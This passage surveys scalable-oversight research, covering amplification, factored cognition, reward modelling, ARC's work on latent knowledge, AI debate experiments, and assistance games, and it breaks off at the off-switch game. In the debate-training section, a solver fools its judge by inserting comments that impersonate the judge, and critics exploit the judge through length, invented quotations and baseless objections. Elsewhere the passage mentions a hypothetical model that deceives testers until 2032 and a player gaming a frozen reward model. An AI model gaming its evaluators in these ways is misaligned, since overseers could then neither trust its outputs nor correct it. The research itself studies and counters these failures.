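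Ordinary mistakes are also a problem. Suppose a person splits a question into ten parts, helpers split each part into ten more, and other helpers split those into ten again. This takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 answers. If each answer is right 99% of the time and all of them must be right, the final answer is right with probability 0.99 to the power 1,111, or about 1 in 71,000. Even a 50% chance would require each answer to be right 99.94% of the time.

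The team therefore needs a way to correct errors. It could answer each question several times and take the majority answer. Or it could frame its questions so that one bad answer in ten does no harm, for example by estimating a railway's cost from ten comparable projects.

| How the team handles mistakes | Answers needed | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer must be right | 1,111 | 0.0014% |
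| Majority of three attempts at each answer | 3,333 | 72% |
| Majority of five attempts at each answer | 5,555 | 99% |
| One attempt, but any question can tolerate one wrong part in ten | 1,111 | 98% |

These figures assume that mistakes are independent. Copies of the same model often make the same mistake on the same question, and then a vote among five copies is no more accurate than a single copy's answer. Training can also pass a shared mistake on to the next model.

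### Tests with puzzles and film reviews

Christiano and colleagues first tested whether the training works when nobody supplies the correct answers. They used five puzzles whose answers a computer can check. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item will be after up to 63 shuffles. For 50 shuffles, it can find where the item is after 25, then work out where an item starting there would be after another 25. In another, it must find the shortest route through a network. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person.

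The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas the ordinary method needed tens of millions of correct answers. Mistakes on easier questions carried over to harder ones, but the loss of accuracy was small enough for the training to succeed. In the shuffling puzzle, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model had been on questions one level easier, because each harder question relied on several of those answers. Some of the programs that split questions also checked for errors. The one for shortest routes, for example, rejected a proposed first step if no link connected it to the starting point.

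This is good evidence that the training can be stable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, because a program did the splitting and the puzzles were easy to divide.

The research organisation Ought (2020) studied that question with human participants and no machine learning. It used the term factored cognition for splitting complex intellectual work into pieces so that each person sees only a small part. In its experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably either true or false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations in rebuttal.

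Each judge saw one step of the argument, but not the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, about half of them for false claims.

| What the judges could see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the main claim | 55% |
| The main claim with quotations | 65% |
| One step of an argument with smaller claims and quotations | 69% |

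With the fullest arguments, the method accepted 1 of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures overstate its accuracy, because Ought chose the passing mark for each row after seeing the results. Under three other scoring rules, accuracy with the fullest arguments ranged from 55% to 67%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the data were not enough to establish whether the extra layer of argument helped.

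The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations supporting it included the words "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer had used for immature adults. The evidence against the claim was spread through the review, and no short quotation could convey it. With a simpler scoring rule, Ought found nine false claims that the judges had accepted. In eight of those cases, the judges had failed to notice that important evidence was missing. Ought suggested larger arguments, simpler steps and rebuttals in the critic's own words, but had not yet tried them.

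### Recursive reward modelling and book summaries

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method closely related to amplification in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A person gives feedback on a system's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the system learns to earn high scores from the reward model. When the work is too difficult for the person to assess alone, systems trained earlier on simpler tasks help.

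One example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take a person far too long. AI assistants could help the person judge the novel by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants first. The approach depends on the assumption that judging a result is usually easier than producing it.

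Leike and his co-authors described their method as a form of iterated amplification, with a learned reward in place of imitation. A system that seeks reward can find solutions no person would have demonstrated, but it can also find flaws in the reward model. In an earlier Atari experiment, whose results they reprinted, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new player against it. The player's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. If the assistants overlook some aspect of a novel, the writing system may likewise handle that aspect in any way. Leike and his co-authors left open whether small mistakes by one generation of assistants would grow in the next or training could correct them.

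In 2021 researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano and Leike, combined splitting with learned rewards to summarise books. They trained versions of GPT-3, a language model, to summarise short passages of fiction, then to summarise the summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The people giving feedback could judge each step without reading the book. Other people, who had read the books, rated about 5% of the final summaries as good as ones written by people. Most were sensible but tended to list events without connecting them.

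The book experiment was a more realistic test than the puzzles, and it showed that people can train a model to do a long task by judging only short pieces of it. However, a fixed procedure still divided the work, and summarising is unusually easy to divide. The disjointed summaries resemble the failures in Ought's experiment, where a passage's meaning depended on text the judge could not see.

### Yudkowsky's objection

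Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his doubts in 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of trustworthy parts need not be trustworthy itself. He adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The man and the rules together can hold a conversation in Chinese, although the man understands none of it. Yudkowsky added that the man's taste in food would not influence what the system ordered from a restaurant. In the same way, a huge bureaucracy of decent people, each handling one fragment of the work, could carry out a harmful plan that none of them understood.

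Yudkowsky offered a test case in which each helper works for a single day, starting with arithmetic and reaching algebra by the evening. He thought that any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus, only by blindly carrying out the steps of some larger program. The intelligence would then be in the program, and the helpers' good intentions would not make it safe. The hard part of alignment would remain, hidden in how the helpers interact.

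Christiano agreed that well-meaning helpers can run a dangerous process, but he thought the danger arises only when something in the system optimises for the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak helpers that do not do this, then combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimisation. Whether this is possible depends largely on how much difficult thinking people can break into parts they understand. He suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and running experiments on them.

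Yudkowsky also objected to the way each model learns from the last team. He granted that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, and found this exciting. But a Go program that plays exactly like a famous master is harder to build than one that beats him, so perfect imitation might require a dangerously capable AI before the scheme could start. An imperfect imitation might have hidden faults. He gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes and passes every test, but also uses the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals.

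Christiano replied that his approach did not depend on perfect imitation. The copies could be much less intelligent than people and make many mistakes, as long as they did no harmful optimising. To guarantee that, he needed informed oversight and reliable behaviour on rare questions. He considered both hard to achieve, and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either were proved impossible.

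In a later discussion, Christiano stressed that each overseer would be nearly as capable as the model it was training. Buck Shlegeris, his co-author on the 2018 paper, guessed that Yudkowsky would object to this too, because even the first useful model might need a learning process powerful enough to develop harmful aims of its own. There would then be no safe model to start from.

The experiments do not settle the dispute. The puzzle experiment cannot settle it because the program that split the puzzles already contained a complete method for solving them. Ought's results give Yudkowsky some support, since its judges approved false claims when the decisive evidence was outside their fragment. But its arguments had only two layers, and a person with more layers might have found that evidence. Neither experiment tested the possibility that worried Yudkowsky most, that a team could succeed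 at a task none of its members understands. Despite his doubts, Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use.

### From amplification to explaining neural networks

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Its first report was about a problem close to informed oversight, which ARC called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates this problem using the example of a model that predicts security-camera footage to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the footage will look normal. The model may contain the information that the camera no longer shows the real room, yet still predict normal footage.

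Asking the model what happened might not help. People can train it only on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, an honest answer is the same as a prediction of what people would believe, so the training does not favour honesty. The visitor who wrote about the trip found ELK convincing as philosophy but had trouble seeing what experiments it implied for existing models.

In its later work, ARC looks for explanations of a network's behaviour in its internal calculations. Christiano and others had asked in 2022 whether there was a general method for estimating a calculation's output by reasoning about its steps. They called such reasoning a heuristic argument. It is less strict than a proof, because the person reasoning can assume that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection.

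An ARC researcher illustrates the idea by estimating what share of the whole numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. One method is to check 100 of them at random and, if 60 have an even number, estimate 60%. A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that odd and even are equally likely and that the result for one number gives no information about another. The 100 results then apply only to the numbers checked, so the estimate stays almost exactly at 50%. If the true share turned out to be far from this, ARC's researchers would expect to find a reason and would add it to the argument.

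This matters for safety because sampling assumes that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a deceptive model that might behave well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests run before then could miss the danger completely, but an estimate based on the model's internal calculations might reveal it. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

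ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the organisation reorganised its research around the narrower goal of beating random sampling. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports the conjecture for one simple type of network, with theory and experiments. Its method calculates how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer.

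The networks in that result have random weights, so they have not learned anything. Trained networks are harder. When Hilton's team tried to estimate rare behaviour in small language models of one to four layers, its methods did better than simple sampling but worse than more sophisticated sampling. The team then moved to simpler random networks.

To apply its methods to a trained model, ARC would have to identify the structure that training has added. Its researchers expect to do this by watching the training, since cryptography suggests that no practical inspection could reveal how some finished programs work. According to the ARC researcher, they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this problem. They also hope to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, which would help against both deception and reward hacking, but nobody has yet stated this goal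 as a precise mathematical claim.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, while still working one day a week for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He describes ARC's programme as a backup in case existing methods of alignment and control fail before AI is broadly superhuman, which he thinks has a 20–30% chance of happening. The programme depends on two claims. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that anyone can find such explanations with reasonable resources. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

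## Can debate between AIs let a weaker judge find the truth?

Iterated amplification relies on a person to divide a hard question into parts. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave most of that work to two competing AI systems, an idea they reached while trying to understand amplification better. The systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge only has to decide which system argued more truthfully, not find the answer.

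Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and training rewards each system for winning. Both sides can be copies of the same model, which keeps them equally strong. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without holding a debate.

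Irving and colleagues gave the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement may change the judge's preference, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change it again. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses because she has abandoned her original answer.

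The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues presented this as something to test, and expected the result to vary with the subject and the judge.

### Why a short debate can settle a long argument

Suppose the case for an answer rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, far too many for anyone to check. In a debate, the opponent picks one claim to attack at each level, so the judge follows a single path of six steps. A seventh level would have ten million claims but add only one step for the judge. If the opponent could have attacked any claim, chose the weakest, and still lost, the judge has some reason to trust the rest.

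Irving and colleagues compared debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a master's move is good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two masters.

They made the argument more precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. In their analogy, the judge is a program that has to work quickly. Alone, it can answer only questions that are quick to solve, a class called P. If an AI proposes a solution, the judge can also handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, as a completed sudoku is. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

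One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and they continue. After 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

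This works because Alice can count a billion numbers perfectly and Bob always knows which half is wrong. Real systems would only approximate perfect play, and Irving and colleagues had no proof that training would bring them close to it. They described a cycle that could stop training from getting there, in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. The judge also has to decide the last step correctly and treat one exposed flaw as decisive, even if the debater who made the mistake was more moving on another point.

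Irving and colleagues raised many of the objections to debate themselves. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both systems for honesty instead, but nobody had a definition of honesty to reward, and the systems could have colluded on a consistent set of lies. Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* asked whether truth would still have the advantage on subjects where facts are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters who were much better than they were at persuasion and deception.

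### Tests with hidden pictures and texts

Language models could not yet hold a useful debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and revealed four or six pixels, one at a time, to the judge, a small neural network that saw only those pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and neither could misreport a pixel.

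| Pixels revealed | Chosen at random | Debate, liar may change story | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures show how often the correct digit won. About half of the improvement with six pixels, and about two-thirds with four, came from making the liar commit to one false answer at the start, which leaves fewer lies to refute. The debaters were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations before each move, so the experiment tested the game under strong play, not whether a model can learn to play it. Random pixels are also a weak baseline. A single honest adviser would probably choose more informative ones, so some of the gain may have come from better selection rather than competition.

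Later researchers did the same with long reading passages, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. The first attempts, in 2022, used debates of one or two turns between people and did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) used longer debates, and judges did better with these than with consultancy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that this held when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

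Khan and colleagues (2024) then found that debate between stronger language models helped weaker judges reach the right answer, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This was encouraging because the obvious worry about debate is that persuasive models will mislead people.

The comparison with consultancy was less convincing. A more persuasive consultant had made the AI judge less accurate, but the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Researchers led by Samuel Arnesen therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), along with a version of Llama that learned by debating itself. With debate, the judge still became more accurate as the debater became stronger, and debate was the only method they tested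 with a significant positive result.

All these tests gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as an imperfect stand-in for greater intelligence. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from finding quotations rather than better checking. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) directly paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Without hidden information, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

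### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out why the results varied. In their version, a proposer solves a problem and defends the solution, and a critic says whether it agrees. The judge sees the full problem and solution. Neither debaters nor consultants have to defend answers they think are wrong. This makes consultancy a fairer baseline, because earlier consultants sometimes had to do so.

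They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points |
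| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points |

Debate made no difference in the second pair, even though the debater was further ahead of its judge in capability than in the first. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. They regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they studied only five pairs.

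The critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no difference. This fits poorly with the theory that the back-and-forth lets a judge settle a question too large to check. But a judge who can see the whole solution to a programming problem may not need a long exchange, and the experiment did not test whether rebuttals help during training.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, before and after the procedure. About half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

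| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

The improvement for people was statistically significant, but more than half of the 16-point rise only brought the judges up to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Because of this, and because the consultancy group started ten points higher, the comparison between debate and consultancy is less clear than the separate changes suggest. Still, people's confidence after a debate was informative, since 75% of those who rated it at 85 or more out of 100 were right.

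The AI judges in the table were not assigned beliefs, and only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken belief, debate strengthened that belief, and the model's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Their results therefore support using debate to help people more than using it to have one AI supervise another.

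### Training a model by debate

These experiments mostly tested whether a debate helps the judge. The 2018 proposal was to train a model by debate and then use its answers. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on difficult mathematics problems in the same year as Elasky's and Carro's studies. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both a solver and a critic, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The researchers knew the correct answers but, in this setup, used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one solver without a critic and another that was rewarded directly using the correct answers.

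Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at recognising correct answers, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the correct answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the last two. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

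The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle mistakes. They think debate training without such limits would end in judge hacking by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and typed in capitals. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver also used capitals and accusations.

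Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models in a similar way and also saw accuracy rise, but their critic increasingly misled the judge with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, which could already solve and criticise most of them. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) approximated training by generating several arguments and keeping the ones most likely to win. It found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic's arguments added little. The group worries that on questions that are hard to check, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate.

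### The obfuscated-arguments problem

In all these experiments, a good critic had a reasonable chance of finding the mistake. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described lies that no critic could be expected to find. They had run debates between people, many about physics problems, and had gradually blocked the usual tricks. For example, to stop a debater from exploiting vague wording, they proposed letting the opponent question a saved copy of that debater, which would not know how the argument had since developed. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument containing a fatal mistake that neither side knew how to find.

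Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published those factors, but a quick test can show that the number is not prime. Suppose the liar claims that it has no prime factors and splits the claim in two, saying that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to keep identifying a false one as the liar splits the range further. Unlike Bob in the prime-counting game, the honest debater doesn't know which half is wrong, so debate fails to expose the lie.

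The liar can also make the same complaint about the honest debater's argument. The proof that the test works has many steps, and the liar can say that one of them must be wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They could not find a similar way to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones in their physics debates.

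Checking steps at random does not help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding it. The other 98% of the time, every step the judge checks is correct, as it would be in an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to survive a few of them. They thought that many important decisions could not be justified in either way. In complexity terms, debaters with limited computing power can reliably settle only questions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also make random checks. MA is far below PSPACE and covers little more than a single adviser could prove in writing. The problem arises even when the honest debater knows the right answer, because an expert's knowledge may rest on experience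 and concepts that are hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed part of this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They designed games in which the honest debater, who argues for the correct answer, has a winning strategy that needs only limited computation, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. The judge needs less computation than the honest debater, which is why they call the method doubly efficient.

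The guarantee applies if the honest debater can carry out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge, but often it cannot. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation an AI can do in a few steps may become impossibly long when written in steps people can follow. The debaters would then have to split up the question without writing out the complete argument, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

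The same three researchers proposed a different game in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses which claim to examine next, and gains if it shows that the estimator's probabilities were wrong. The process repeats until they reach a claim a person can check.

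Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 smaller claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give every claim a 99% chance of being true, which implies that one is probably false. That is enough to reject the argument. The prover could discredit these estimates by pointing to the false claim, but it does not know which one it is. The estimator no longer has to find the mistake, only to give probabilities that the prover cannot improve on.

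However, a dishonest estimator can still undermine an honest prover by giving each of the 100 claims a probability of 99% when all of them are true. If the conclusion needs every claim, it again looks doubtful. The theorem therefore requires a stable argument, in which small changes to these probabilities barely affect the conclusion. This resembles the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano already thought a judge could trust. The new game removes the need to find a hidden mistake, but it does not guarantee that an honest expert can win with a long argument that depends on every step.

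According to the summary in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the other conditions are that the prover can reduce the claim to checkable ones in a manageable number of rounds, and that the estimator plays its best response to the prover's strategy. Guan and Hou tried to meet these conditions by training two copies of a small Llama model on questions about long texts. The training failed, and the models settled into strategies that were uninformative or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. However, their model had only about a billion parameters and sometimes could not even produce a valid probability, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a much stronger model would behave.

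### A safety case based on debate

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has made debate part of its research. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues there sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument in this case is that debate training can help produce an honest system if debate provides a trustworthy reward. It also assumes that training converges, the model explores enough possible strategies, and obfuscated arguments do not defeat the judge.

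Kenton and colleagues' results support some of these assumptions, at least in mathematics. The judge's verdicts remained useful for much of training, and when the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages, they saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018. They also told some solvers to give wrong answers, and training overcame the instruction. But the effect of a prompt is easy to train away. A model that had learned to mislead people during earlier training might not answer honestly often enough for further training to reinforce honesty.

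The institute has also suggested using several judges, an idea Irving and colleagues had considered in 2018. Carro and colleagues found some support for it. A simple majority vote of human judges was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it, and weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy. Panels of copies of one AI model did no better with seven members than with three, presumably because the copies make the same mistakes. Such mistakes matter because a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, as Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed theoretically.

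### Does the theory reach real judges?

Supporters can argue that debate is the only method in this family with a substantial theory. Amplification shares the analogy with PSPACE, because that class can also be defined by repeatedly splitting questions, but the later results on limited computing power and obfuscation are about debate. The theory has been useful even where it fell short. Because the 2018 result explicitly assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, Barnes and Christiano could work out what would go wrong when that assumption failed, and the protocols of 2023 and 2025 addressed specific weaknesses. Recursive reward modelling assumes that judging is easier than doing, and has no comparable theorem about when that holds.

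*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper mentioned a zero-sum game without formally analysing it, and that some later work studied games invented only for analysis and training. On this view, researchers have still largely not examined what two superintelligent debaters would actually do in front of a judge.

Most of the experiments also had a judge read an ordinary exchange or a single critique instead of using the recursive games that the theorems describe. Anthropic (2023) chose one continuous transcript because it expected this to be less brittle than a tree, and accepted that settling some questions would become very resource-intensive or impossible. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether a final answer was correct, so even after noticing a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have to solve the problem itself. In the theory,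 finding the disputed step is supposed to spare the judge that work. The good results in mathematics are therefore evidence for training with a critic, and only indirectly for the theorems.

The judge is the hardest part of debate to account for in theory. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that existing methods assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. Researchers who want to know whether a model is scheming, for instance, may have to decide how much evidence an experiment on a different model provides, and experts can disagree about that no matter how finely they divide the question. Dividing a question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often this is true in alignment research.

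Even in mathematics, where every answer was right or wrong, the judge limited how well debate worked. In two further experiments, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the correct verdicts during training. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded it for doing so itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

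## How do assistance games try to make a machine defer to people?

Amplification and debate aim to give a machine better feedback on its work, whereas Stuart Russell criticises the objective it is given. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people write down a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. This is safe only if the objective is complete, and people are bad at writing complete objectives. Russell's textbook describes a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

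Russell's book proposes three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise people's preferences, it starts out uncertain about those preferences, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. The principles are meant to make the machine defer to people, since a machine that may be wrong about its goal has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. Philosophers dispute whether preferences are the right target.

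### A game with a hidden goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, but it treated the person as part of the robot's surroundings. In the 2016 game, the person is a second player, who can choose an action partly for its effect on the robot.

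The original name for assistance games comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. On its own, this method is a poor way to build a helper, because a robot that watched its owner get coffee and adopted the owner's reward would try to get coffee for itself. The robot in an assistance game always has the objective of maximising the person's reward, and learning about the person makes it better at this.

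The table lists the parts of the game, with an example from the same paper in which a person and a robot make office supplies.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the person owns, and which round it is |
| Aᴴ | The person's actions | Make two staples, two paperclips or one of each |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | Make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each |
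| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new items join the stock |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, a parameter that only the person observes | Any number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers favouring paperclips |
| R | The reward both players receive, given the state, the actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and value of θ, which both players know | Every value of θ is equally likely |
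| γ | The discount on later rewards | 1, meaning no discount, in the calculation below |

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions based on what a player has observed. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), the total discounted reward over all steps t. The robot never observes θ, so it has to estimate θ from what the person does.

### Why teaching can beat an expert demonstration

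In the office-supplies game, the person acts once while the robot watches, and then the robot acts once alone. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more than paperclips. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its best estimate is the middle of that range, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each.

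| The person makes | Reward | The robot then makes | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.10 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people behave as if nobody were watching, so it doesn't account for this kind of teaching.

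The same paper tested the idea in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each run, a program playing the person steered a robot around a grid where some areas gave more reward than others. In the second half, the robot started from a random place and had to earn as much reward as it could. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstration visited both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and earned more of it after instructive demonstrations. They worked best when the robot expected the person to be fairly competent but not perfect. The experiment shows what a good teacher should do, but no people took part, so it doesn't show whether real users would do it.

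Asking questions is worthwhile for a similar reason. A robot learning to make coffee might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. It needs no special reward for asking, because the answer helps it earn more of the reward it shares with the person. Designers do not have to program curiosity or teaching separately, provided the two players' strategies fit together. Researchers calculate the best pair of strategies as if the players could agree on them beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that nobody can program the human player.

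### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot has a planned action and three options. It can bypass the off switch and act. It can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

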